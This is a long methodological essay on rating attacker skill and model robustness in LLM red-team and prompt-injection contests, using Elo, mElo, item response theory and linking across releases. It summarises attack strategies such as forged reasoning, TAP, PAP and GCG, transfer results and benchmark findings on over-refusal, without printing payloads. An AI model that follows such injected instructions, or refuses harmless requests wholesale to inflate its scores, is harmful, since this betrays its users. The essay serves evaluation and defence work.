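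Balduzzi and colleagues also show that copying one competitor can change the others' ratings. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and all three have a rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C moves A to −63 and B to +63. The new ratings imply that B would beat A about two times in three, although A wins nine times in ten. A red-team contest in which dozens of entrants share one template has the same problem.

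Ratings can also go wrong when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a case in which player A beats both B and C slightly more than half the time, while B almost always beats C. If A wins 55% of games against each opponent and B wins 95% against C, Elo ranks B first.

This can't happen in a red-team evaluation where every attacker makes the same number of attempts on every target model. If everyone finds A harder than B, A has fewer successes against it and gets the higher rating. But it can happen when the link between A and B is indirect. Take these log-odds of success, where the fit sees only the pairs that aren't in brackets:

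| | Against M | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | −2 | 0 | (0.5) |
| Attacker Y | 0 | (−1) | −0.5 |

Both attackers would find A harder to attack than B by 0.5. But in the fit, X's results place A 2 below M in robustness and Y's results place B 0.5 above M, so B comes out 2.5 more robust than A. This happens because X is unusually bad at attacking M. With only these four results the fit is perfect, so the analyst could not detect the error from the output.

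### Adding dimensions

The remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose is multidimensional Elo, or mElo. In its simplest form, each player has a rating *r* and two more numbers, *a* and *b*, and the log-odds that *i* beats *j* are

*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ

mElo was tested on seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while mElo got all three right. Across all eight programs, the overall error in the predicted probabilities was 0.85 with Elo and 0.35 with mElo.

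For attackers and target models, one extra number each is enough, because only matches between the two sides occur:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − β + *u* · *v*

Here *u* describes the attacker's speciality and *v* the target model's weakness. Suppose θ = 0 and β = 1 throughout, *u* is 1 for attacker 1 and −1 for attacker 2, and *v* is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. These values give log-odds of 0 and −2 and reproduce the whole table.

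But this success proves nothing, because the equation now has as many free parameters as the table has cells. With 464 entrants and 13 target models, as in the prompt injection competition, the single scale needs 476 free parameters and the extra term adds 474 more. Separating an entrant's general skill from their speciality requires data from attacks on at least two target models with different values of *v*, and checking the result requires at least three. The average entrant can have tried only about four. Giving one value of *u* to each type of attack would be more realistic than giving one to each person.

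mElo doesn't solve the problem of copies either, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out. Balduzzi and colleagues offer a separate method for that, called Nash averaging. In red-team terms, one side picks the mix of attackers that is hardest to resist and the other picks the mix of target models that is hardest to break. Each target model's rating is its average performance against that mix of attackers. Identical attackers share one weight, so adding copies changes nothing. If a single scale does hold, all the weight goes to the strongest attacker, which many security researchers would consider the right test anyway. The main drawback is that a small change in the data can shift the weights abruptly.

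### Three dimensions in safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how many dimensions safety has. It tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. A correct answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth.

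The first stage of the analysis fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ratings. The second stage applied factor analysis to the ratings of the 134 language models with complete data. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ratings, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These percentages apply to the ratings, not to individual answers, which vary much more.

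Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them:

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and, more surprisingly, Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a medical benchmark.

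Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, while refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65.

OR-Bench-Hard loads on its factor with the opposite sign from the other three. Its ratings correlated negatively with those for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77), so language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a target model's β by making it refuse more of everything. Stanford AIMS Lab warns about this and recommends including harmless requests in every red-team evaluation. The higher β would be real, since attackers would succeed less often, but users would have more of their harmless requests refused.

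The case for at least two dimensions is strong. As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional models directly to the individual answers and tested them on language models left out of the fit. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, was best with two dimensions. The largest fitted model had about 25,000 parameters for 134 language models, and the team says it can't cleanly decide between two dimensions and three.

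I'm more sceptical of the third dimension because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. Some of what they share may come from this scoring method rather than from how the language models behave.

This is also weaker evidence against a single β than the number of factors suggests. Truthfulness and over-refusal differ from resistance to attack, and nobody would expect one number to measure all three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, but AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also test refusal and fell into other groups.

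### What fixed questions leave out

In this study, every language model received the same questions and answered each once, whereas a human attacker or a program such as TAP reads the refusal and changes the request. Two target models with the same rating on fixed questions could differ greatly in how quickly an attacker learns to break them, and analyzing single answers to those questions cannot detect the difference. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter test can reproduce a benchmark's score without predicting safety in deployment.

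*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that fixed disguises almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, so results from those attacks barely distinguish the two models. Fable 5 was harder to break with both TAP and the persuasion procedure PAP, but the gap in log-odds was about 0.6 with TAP and 2.0 with PAP. Giving each target model a single β would therefore produce a compromise between the two gaps.

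### Rerunning successful attacks on other target models

After the prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one target model would work on others. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of target model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on all 13 target models from the competition, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. Four of these 15 models can't process images, so they faced only the 2,449 attacks that didn't need images.

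The results depended strongly on where an attack came from:

| Attacks that had broken | Number | Success rate on other target models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable target models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses, whereas attacks on vulnerable target models often use simpler methods. A single robustness scale offers a simpler explanation of why attacks transfer more often from robust target models to weak ones than the reverse. An attack that breaks a very robust model is probably strong, so it should break weaker ones too, while an attack that breaks a weak model may be strong or weak, so it will usually fail against a robust one.

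If robustness is a single scale, an attack should also work at least as often on a less robust model as on the one it first broke. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had broken Opus, at least half worked on Opus again. The lowest success rate on any other model was 44%, but with only 44 attacks, chance could easily explain the difference.

*AnchorRep* (2026), a study of a defence against transferred attacks, found a similar pattern at the extremes. It used GCG, the automated search for adversarial text, with 19 openly available language models as both sources and targets. Llama-3 and Phi-2 resisted at least 99% of the attacks from every source, while 60% to 82% of the attacks from each source succeeded against NeuralChat. However, attacks transferred better on average within a family of related models than between families, which a single scale can't explain.

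### How the selection of attacks shapes the result

Some of the one-way pattern would appear even if no common scale existed. If the same 100,000 attacks were tried on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the competition's success rates about 500 would break Opus and 8,500 would break Gemini. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 42 attacks would break both by chance. That is 8.5% of the attacks that broke Opus, but only 0.5% of those that broke Gemini.

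The asymmetry on its own is therefore poor evidence. The 44% transfer rate of the Opus attacks is much better evidence, since it is far above the 8.5% expected from unrelated weaknesses. The failure of the Qwen attacks on Opus is weak evidence, because ordinary attempts on Opus succeeded 0.5% of the time, and at that rate 276 attacks would produce only one or two successes.

The Opus attacks may also have had easier goals. In the main waves, entrants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and other target models were probably easier to break in those 13 too. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenario would remove this effect. Dziemian and colleagues add that entrants could adapt a method from one target model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

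The overall transfer rates mainly show resistance to attacks that worked on vulnerable target models, because those models supplied most of the set. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 attacks, compared with 44 from Opus. Opus had the lowest overall rate, at 2.5%, or about 67 successes. At least 22 of those were reruns of attacks that had already succeeded against Opus, so its rate for attacks from other sources was at most 1.7%.

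### Evidence against a single scale

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest target model to break in the competition, but under transfer its rate of 45% was below those of Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Its results in the competition also varied by setting:

| | Tool use | Computer use | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All target models | 4.8% | 3.1% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9% | 16.2% | +0.7 |
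| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 1.1% | +0.6 |

In tool use, the AI model calls software functions. In computer use, it reads screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. Attacks generally succeeded less often in computer use than in tool use, but more often against Gemini and Opus. The gap between these two models is almost the same in both settings (2.8 and 2.9), so a single scale describes that pair well, but it doesn't work for comparing either of them with the other models.

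Gemini's change of rank may have the same cause. Computer use accounts for 8 of the 41 scenarios, but only 230 of the 2,679 transferred attacks, or about 9%. A set with few attacks in Gemini's weakest setting would make Gemini look more robust. If so, the two findings are only one piece of evidence against a single scale.

Some attack types also seemed to work better on particular model families. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each family. Forged reasoning worked well on every family. Forged formatting was among the best methods against the Claude and GPT models, while the openly available models were more susceptible to other strategies. This is suggestive, but most attempts combined several strategies, and a few prolific entrants who each favoured one strategy could have produced the pattern.

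The separate results from the competition's two judges are stronger evidence. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those successes also passed the second judge, which scored the visible reply on criteria such as concealment. Opus and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. Among the more robust target models, the share of harmful actions that also passed the second judge ranged from 24% to 46%, with no consistent pattern across families. Nova 2 Lite was more robust than Nova 1 Premier overall, but a larger share of its harmful actions passed the second judge (38% against 33%). Resisting an instruction and revealing it after following it seem to be partly separate, and β combines them.

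### Checking the assumption

The simplest check compares the actual number of successes in each group of attempts with the number the fit predicts. If *n* attempts each have a predicted success rate *p* and *s* of them succeed, the standardised residual is

*z* = (*s* − *np*)/√(*np*(1 − *p*))

With 100 attempts in each cell of the example with stories and code, the fit predicts 31 successes in every cell, but the attackers achieved either 50 or 12. Every residual is therefore about 4 in size, and residuals larger than 2 in either direction should be rare if the single scale holds. Most individual attackers make too few attempts for this check, so an evaluator should group attackers by type, such as human experts, persuasion programs and search programs, and group target models by family, ideally before looking at the results. Attempts that reuse one method aren't independent, which makes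 large residuals more common than the formula implies.

For attackers with many attempts, person-fit statistics provide a similar check. They measure how surprising a test taker's pattern of answers is, given their overall rating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to detect language models that had instructions to behave more cautiously on only some questions. It flagged at least 80% of such cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. In a red-team contest, the same statistic could pick out specialists, who break some robust target models but fail against easy ones.

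A stricter check is to predict results that were left out of the fit. The evaluator removes every attempt by one attacker on one target model, fits the rest, predicts the missing success rate, and repeats this for other pairs. Removing random attempts instead would make the test too easy, because the remaining attempts by the same attacker on the same target model would still indicate that pair's success rate. If attacker 2's attempts on B are removed from the example, the single scale predicts log-odds of −4, or a 2% success rate, but the true rate is 50%.

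The evaluator can run the same test with an extra dimension and keep that dimension only if the predictions improve. Comparing how well the models fit their training data isn't enough. In the study of safety benchmarks, AIC, a common criterion for such comparisons, kept improving with every added dimension.

Finally, an evaluator can estimate a separate β for each setting. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) did something close to this with a mixed model that had random offsets for participants and prompts, and let the effect of each target model depend on whether the prompt included images. Its coefficients give these differences from GPT-4o in the log-odds of a successful attack:

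| | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Qwen VL Plus | +3.5 | +0.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | +4.3 | +2.1 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. Qwen VL Plus is about as robust as GPT-4o against text prompts, but with image prompts the odds of a successful attack are about 34 times as high for Qwen VL Plus as for GPT-4o. A single β for Qwen VL Plus would overstate the risk for a developer who only needs text and understate it for one who accepts images.

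Using a separate scale for each setting divides the data, so each rating becomes less precise. A compromise is to give each target model an overall β plus a deviation for each setting, and to estimate how much the deviations vary. If the deviations are small compared with the differences between target models, one rating is an adequate summary. If they are as large as those for Qwen VL Plus, the evaluator should publish a rating for each setting. Combining those ratings into a single figure requires deciding how much each setting matters, which depends on how people will use the target model.

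## Comparing target models across attacker pools and releases

Developers usually want to compare a new release with the one it replaces, but the attackers have often changed in the meantime. Fitting robustness ratings doesn't solve this by itself, because an analyst usually sets the zero point at the average skill of one contest's attackers. A rating of 2 from last year and 1.7 from this year therefore have different zero points.

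### How linking works

Exam boards have this problem every year. The new paper may be harder than the old one, and the new candidates may be better prepared, so marks alone can't show which group knows more. A common solution is to use some of the same questions in both papers and keep them secret in between. If the new candidates do better on the shared questions, they are probably more able, and any remaining difference in marks comes from the papers. Testing specialists call this **linking**, and the shared questions an **anchor**. Item response theory (IRT) allows comparisons between AI systems that took different tests, as long as the tests have something in common, and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends it partly for this reason.

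In red teaming, the anchor can be an attacker, a set of attacks or a target model, as long as it stays the same. Suppose target model A is in two rounds of a contest, and the analyst sets the average attacker's rating to 0 in each. A's robustness is 2 in the first round and 1.2 in the second, where a new release, R, gets 1.7. A hasn't changed, so the second round's attackers must be stronger by 0.8 on average. Adding 0.8 to every second-round rating, for attackers and target models alike, returns A to 2 and puts R at 2.5. R is therefore 0.5 more robust than A, but comparing its unadjusted 1.7 with A's first-round 2 would make it look 0.3 less robust.

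The link also allows comparisons with target models that have left the contest. If B's robustness was 1 lower than A's in the first round, R's is 1.5 higher than B's, although no round included both R and B. Each comparison used to link two models adds error. If every comparison within a round has a standard error of 0.15, the gap between R and B has a standard error of 0.21. Over six rounds in which only neighbouring rounds share a target model, the gap between a model from the first round and one from the last has a standard error of 0.37. Keeping one anchor in all six rounds reduces this to 0.21.

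Adding a constant is enough only if both scales have the same unit. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tests this for AI benchmarks by fitting

*g*(new score) = α + β · *g*(old score) + error

where *g* is a transformation such as the log-odds. Here β is a slope, not a robustness, and a slope of 1 means that a simple shift is enough. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, and seven systems had results on two versions of its test. The slope between them was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If a red-team contest had the same slope, a release 2 units above the anchor on the new scale would be only 1.66 above it on the old one, and a simple shift would overstate its robustness by 0.34.

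Costa calculates that an organiser with six or seven shared systems can reliably detect only slope errors of about 25%. Detecting a 10% error would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, or fewer if the organiser chose them to cover a wide range of scores. A contest with 13 target models cannot retain that many from the previous round. Hundreds of returning attackers could provide more information about the slope, but only if their skills hadn't changed.

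### Returning attackers

People who attack in two rounds provide a link at no extra cost, but they learn between rounds. Suppose an attacker had a skill of 1 last year and has improved by 0.5 without the analyst noticing. The analyst still assumes a skill of 1:

| Attacker's real skill | Target model's real robustness | ASR | Robustness the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (last year) | 2.0 | 26.9% | 2.0 |
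| 1.5 (this year) | 2.0 | 37.8% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (this year) | 2.5 | 26.9% | 2.0 |

In the middle row, the new release is as robust as the old one but appears 0.5 less robust. In the bottom row, the developer has improved robustness by 0.5, but the comparison shows no change. The change in ASR can be easy to overlook when success is rare, since the same rise in skill increases an ASR of 1% to only 1.6%. The error also accumulates. If attackers improve by 0.5 between consecutive rounds, an analyst who assumes constant skill will be wrong by 2 after four intervals.

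Analysts can measure how much returning attackers have improved by having them try an old target model again, but this may overstate their general improvement because they already know that model's weaknesses. If their general skill has risen by 0.5 and they have gained another 0.4 against the old model alone, the analyst will estimate a rise of 0.9 and overestimate the new release's robustness by 0.4. New entrants who attack both models don't have this prior knowledge.

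Organisers often invite back the attackers who did best. Some of them were lucky, so their estimated skills are too high, and their more ordinary results the next time make the new release look more robust than it is. Random effects for attacker skill reduce this error, provided the fit includes the attackers who weren't invited back.

Developers also learn from returning attackers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,500 hours of red teaming by two outside firms on the company's first open-weight model. Reflection trained Beam on failures from earlier rounds. This is sensible engineering, but if the same people return, their earlier methods will work less well than their old ratings predict, even if the new release is no more robust against anyone else.

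### Frozen attack programs

An automated attacker can repeat exactly the same procedure next year only if the evaluator freezes its language model, its instructions, its attempt limit and the software that runs it. The provider of a hosted model may withdraw or change it, so a model with open weights is safer.

The larger risk is that developers train against the program, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Suppose a program has a skill of 1 and a developer's training makes the new release 2 units harder for that program to break, but no harder for other attackers. A release with a general robustness of 2 will then have an ASR of 4.7% instead of 26.9%, and the fit will put its robustness at 4.

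An attack program's training can also bias comparisons between target models. Gray Swan tested Beam with its attack program Shade, and Reflection AI warns that such comparisons need caution because Shade's prompt-injection attacker trained against Claude models. It may therefore be unusually good at attacking Claude. Gray Swan also trains Shade on techniques from its public contests. If it retrains Shade as new techniques appear, next year's version will be a different attacker.

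An evaluator could withhold one program from developers and use others to find weaknesses that developers can train on. The drawback is that developers never get to fix the weaknesses the withheld program finds.

### Stored attacks

A fixed set of attacks is the closest equivalent of shared exam questions. Its prompts can't improve, and replaying them takes little effort. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that an exam question that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. Adaptive exams therefore limit how often any question appears. The same precaution would help in red teaming, because using an attack on a hosted target model sends the attack's text to the developer's servers. An evaluator could test each release on a different random part of the set, since a fitted statistical model can still put the results on one scale.

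The 2,679 attacks from the prompt injection competition are no longer fully secret. Dziemian and colleagues published a subset and gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. A laboratory can therefore train its next release on attacks later used to test it.

An attack set is biased towards newer target models even if it is kept perfectly secret. Every attack in this one had broken at least one of the competition's 13 models, while later releases had no part in the selection. Dziemian and colleagues also ran the set on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, and the attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 344 of the attacks were in the set because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked on it again, the other attacks would still have a success rate of about 37% against that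 model. Selection for success against Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't explain most of the gap, though entrants may also have adapted some of the other attacks from ones that worked on it.

Eventually, old attacks fail too often to distinguish between target models. Reflection AI tried a published template from the AgentDojo benchmark 949 times on each target model. The template succeeded on 17.9% of attempts against DeepSeek V4 Flash and on none against its successor, V4.1 Flash. With 95% confidence, the successor's true rate is below about 0.3%, so the improvement against this template is at least 4.2 in log-odds. The result is very weak evidence about other attacks. In another test, an AI attacker that adapted over several turns got V4 Flash to carry out harmful tasks 52.7% of the time and V4.1 Flash 4.4% of the time. That makes a broad improvement much more plausible, although the test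 covered malicious users rather than prompt injection.

### Retained target models

Keeping an old target model in each new round measures the change in the attackers directly. It is also the only option when both the people and the programs are new. But providers withdraw old models and may change a hosted model without changing its name.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe two ways to check for such changes. An auditor can rerun a 40-question test and compare the new rating with the old one, or can check the model's answers to a larger set of questions against its stored answers. The second method can detect a substitute with the same overall rating. For this method, they collected answers from 16 hosted models on 500 questions each and used repeated runs to measure how often a model's answers differ between runs.

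An organiser can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but has to keep its prompt and surrounding software as well, because a new default prompt would make the model useless as an anchor. When Reflection AI added a short instruction telling AI agents to ignore commands in the content they read, the AgentDojo template's success rate fell from 32.5% to 5.2% on GPT-OSS-120B and from 43.4% to 1.1% on Inkling 1T. The log-odds of success fell by 2.2 and 4.2 without any change to the weights.

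Open-weight models also tend to be less robust than the best closed ones. Skilled attackers may break them so often that the results provide little information, and a link to a much more robust release depends heavily on the slope. If newcomers can copy published attacks that work on the old target model, they will look more skilled than they are, and the new release will look more robust than it is.

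### Using several anchors

Different anchors tend to cause errors in different directions:

| Unnoticed change of 0.5 | Error in the new release's rating |
|---|---|
| Returning attackers become more skilled | 0.5 too low |
| The developer trains the release against a frozen program | 0.5 too high |
| The developer trains the release on the stored attacks | 0.5 too high |
| Attackers learn a retained target model's particular weaknesses | 0.5 too high |

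Each row assumes that the analyst uses only that anchor, but using two different anchors can give a useful range. Suppose a release measures 0.2 less robust than its predecessor with returning attackers as the anchor, and 0.9 more robust with a frozen program. If attackers have only improved and the developer has trained against the program, the true change probably lies between those figures, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

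Two anchors protect less than they seem to if they could fail in the same way. If a developer has trained on both a program's attacks and the stored attacks, the two anchors may give similar wrong estimates. An organiser with three anchors can sometimes identify the faulty one. If the estimated rise in attackers' skill is 0.7 and 0.8 from two retained target models but 2.4 from a third, the third has probably become easier to break, perhaps because somebody published a method. The organiser should investigate before dropping it, and should report the results with and without it.

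### Standardised attack success rates

Few readers will know how to interpret a robustness rating of 2.5. Once the ratings are on one scale, an analyst can convert them back into percentages by predicting how each target model would fare against the same stated mix of attackers. Public health statisticians do something similar when they compare two countries' death rates as if both had the same age distribution.

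Suppose a **reference pool** has groups of attackers with skills θ_g and shares w_g. The standardised ASR of target model *j* is

Σ w_g / (1 + e^−(θ_g − β_j))

In the example of experts and novices, a half-and-half pool gives A a standardised ASR of 15.8% and B one of 31.0%, which restores the correct order. The new release R fits into the same table. Its raw ASR below assumes that half the attackers in the later round had a skill of 1.8 and half a skill of −0.2:

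| | Raw ASR | Standardised, 50% experts | Standardised, 20% experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.5% | 15.8% | 9.2% |
| B | 19.5% | 31.0% | 19.5% |
| R | 19.7% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Against a common pool, the ASR for B is about three times that for R, although the raw figures make the two look about equally robust. The target models rank in the same order for both reference pools, as they always do under the basic equation, but the percentages depend heavily on the pool. A standardised ASR without a description of the pool is therefore no easier to interpret than a raw one.

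If target models differ in discrimination, the choice of attacker pool can also change their ranking. Models C and D from the earlier example have almost equal ASRs, 38.4% and 38.9%, when half the pool are experts. With 20% experts, the ASRs are 31.5% and 18.4%, and with 80% they are 45.4% and 59.4%. An evaluator should choose the pool before seeing the results, or publish results for several pools.

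When plenty of experts and novices have attacked every target model, the analyst can average the two groups' observed rates using the chosen weights. The analyst needs the fitted equation when some combinations of attacker group and target model are missing, and the result then depends on whether the equation holds for those combinations. For example, if only novices attacked a target model, its standardised ASR for experts is an extrapolation.

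The analyst also has to keep the goals, the judge and the number of attempts the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

The interval around a standardised ASR should include the uncertainty in the link. If R's robustness has a standard error of 0.2, its standardised ASR of 10.6% has a 95% interval from about 7.5% to 14.6%.

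### Evidence from AI benchmarks

Researchers have linked ordinary benchmarks more often than red-team exercises. The Epoch Capabilities Index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and it links the benchmarks through AI models tested on several of them. Shared target models could link red-team contests in the same way, but a contest's attackers improve, while a benchmark's questions stay the same.

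The closest test for jailbreaks is the May 2026 study *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. The researchers tried to predict each target model's ASR on all 2,622 attacks in their set. They repeatedly drew 50 of their 79 target models to fit the equation and tested it on the other 29. Using five probes, the Rasch fit predicted ASRs with a mean error of 0.125. With five probes, combining a target model's own results with its similarity to other models already gave better predictions than assuming it resembled others from the same developer.

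This supports using a short fixed attack set to place a new release on an existing scale. However, the splits were random, so the fit could use newer target models to predict older ones. A developer needs to predict newer models from older ones, so a fairer test would fit the equation to models released before some date and predict the ASRs of later ones. The study also can't show how the target models would fare against attackers who revise their prompts.

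*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that simple averages rank AI systems badly when the data are sparse and systems face tasks of unequal difficulty, while IRT recovers the right order. Much of the evidence comes from data that the researchers simulated from a two-parameter IRT model, which they acknowledge favours methods that account for difficulty. The simulations confirm that IRT works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often those assumptions hold in practice.

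*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares four fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions, using realistic values from six benchmarks. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that scaled better could produce unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

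Red-team contests avoid part of this problem because they have hundreds of attackers and only a dozen or two target models, so their data is closer to that of an exam with many candidates and few questions. But attackers' skills are unlikely to follow a bell curve when a few experts account for most of the successes and most entrants have none. Before trusting a fitting method on the real data, an analyst should simulate results with the contest's pattern of attempts and check that the method recovers the ratings used to generate them.

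Small samples also make it hard to choose good anchors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their AI models in half, picked the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half, and tested those questions on the other half. On HarmBench, the questions kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding priors raised this to 76%. Attacks that look best in one round are therefore likely to work less well as anchors in the next. The researchers also rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, so the basic Rasch equation was too simple for those benchmarks, at least when the AI model was the test taker.

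Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on theories of AI capability, raise a more basic objection. IRT treats mistakes as random once ability and difficulty are known, but AI models make systematic mistakes that depend on wording, settings and context. Jo and Wilson suggest adding a term for the effect of wording and assuming that this effect averages to zero over the natural ways of asking a question. That assumption would fail badly in red teaming, because attackers search for the wording that works best.

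Treating the attacker as the test taker answers part of the objection, because θ is then supposed to measure how well the attacker finds a model's systematic weaknesses. It doesn't help when one attacker finds a weakness that exists in only one target model, or when settings change between releases. Jo and Wilson also note that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different IRT ratings. Readers who are given only fitted ratings have to accept the equation along with the data, which is a good reason to publish the raw ASR too.

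### How contests and developers compare releases

According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan held its prompt injection competition in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest target models for each round. This keeps the contest relevant and limits the value of leaked attacks, but it also makes rounds harder to compare. If no scenario or target model carries over, returning entrants are the main remaining link between rounds, and they have had months to improve.

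The planned changes also affect difficulty. Dziemian and colleagues ran most target models without extended reasoning in the round they describe. For the next round, they wanted to test models both with and without it, use more realistic tool and computer scenarios, and balance the number of scenarios in each setting. These are improvements, but any of them could make a later ASR differ from an earlier one. Gray Swan will run the stored 2,679 attacks on other target models on request, which could help link results across rounds despite the set's bias towards newer releases.

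Developers often compare their own releases directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 across tests of AI agents, with the largest gains against prompt injection. Such a comparison needs linking if the older model's figure came from its own release, when the attackers were different, but not if both models faced the same attackers at the same time with the same settings.

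Anthropic updated one of its multi-turn test suites for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. It describes Sonnet 5's overall performance as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's, but comparing the two on the updated suite requires rerunning Sonnet 4.6, because its old score on easier attacks would make Sonnet 5 look worse than it is. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A record low is informative only if the attacks haven't changed and the developer hasn't trained on them.

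Differences between releases are often small enough that a change in attacker skill could explain them. The blogger cozypet, in *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, cites figures from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 9.6% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 6.0% on Opus 4.7. The gap is 0.51 in log-odds, about what an unnoticed rise of 0.5 in attacker skill would produce. If both models faced the same attacks, Opus 4.8 was less robust to them, but if the attacks improved between the two tests, the models could be equally robust.

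Opus 4.7's 6.0% is comparable to the 63% that The Decoder gives for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts only if the two tests used the same attacks, goals and reasoning settings, which the percentages alone don't show. If they did, the difference would be an improvement of 3.3 in log-odds over two releases.

Combining results from different studies can distort a comparison between models, even when the attack procedure is the same. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) reports that TAP succeeded on 11.5% of goals against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Claude Fable 5. Franco's study of the same two models reports 8.5% and 5.0%. The success rates differ between studies, but the gaps between the models are similar, at 0.69 and 0.57 in log-odds. Combining Franco's rate for Opus 4.8 with AI4I's rate for Fable 5 would give a gap of only 0.36. Comparing the two models within each study avoids this problem.

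Opus 4.8 appears in both the jailbreak study and the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, but that doesn't put Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 on the same scale. AI4I tested jailbreaks, while the figures for Opus 4.7 concern prompt injection, and a developer can improve resistance to one without improving resistance to the other.

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three large developers published about prompt injection and found that Anthropic gave success rates for between 1 and 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google did not. These rates help a reader match the number of attempts across reports, but they don't show who made the attempts.

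No large developer or contest organiser appears to publish robustness ratings linked across releases. Attacker-level records are also scarce. Outside the organisers, only the UK and US government institutes received the full records of the prompt injection competition. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) came with a public dataset and analysis code for an earlier prompt injection contest, so releasing contest data on a large scale is feasible. Joint estimation requires such a dataset to identify which attempts came from the same attacker.

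### A design for comparable evaluations

Consider a contest with 12 target models, two of them retained from earlier rounds, and 200 attackers. At least one retained model should have open weights, and both should keep their original prompts and settings. The organiser could run the contest as follows:

1. Assign each attacker one retained target model and three of the ten new ones at random, in random order and under invented names.
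2. Require 20 attempts on each, using the same list of goals, and pay the same reward for a success on any target model.
3. After those 80 attempts, let attackers choose their own targets and goals.
4. Run a frozen attack program and a secret set of stored attacks on all 12 target models.

The organiser should base the main comparison on the assigned attempts and report the free ones separately. The next round should include both returning and new attackers, so that the organiser can compare how the two groups perform on the retained models.

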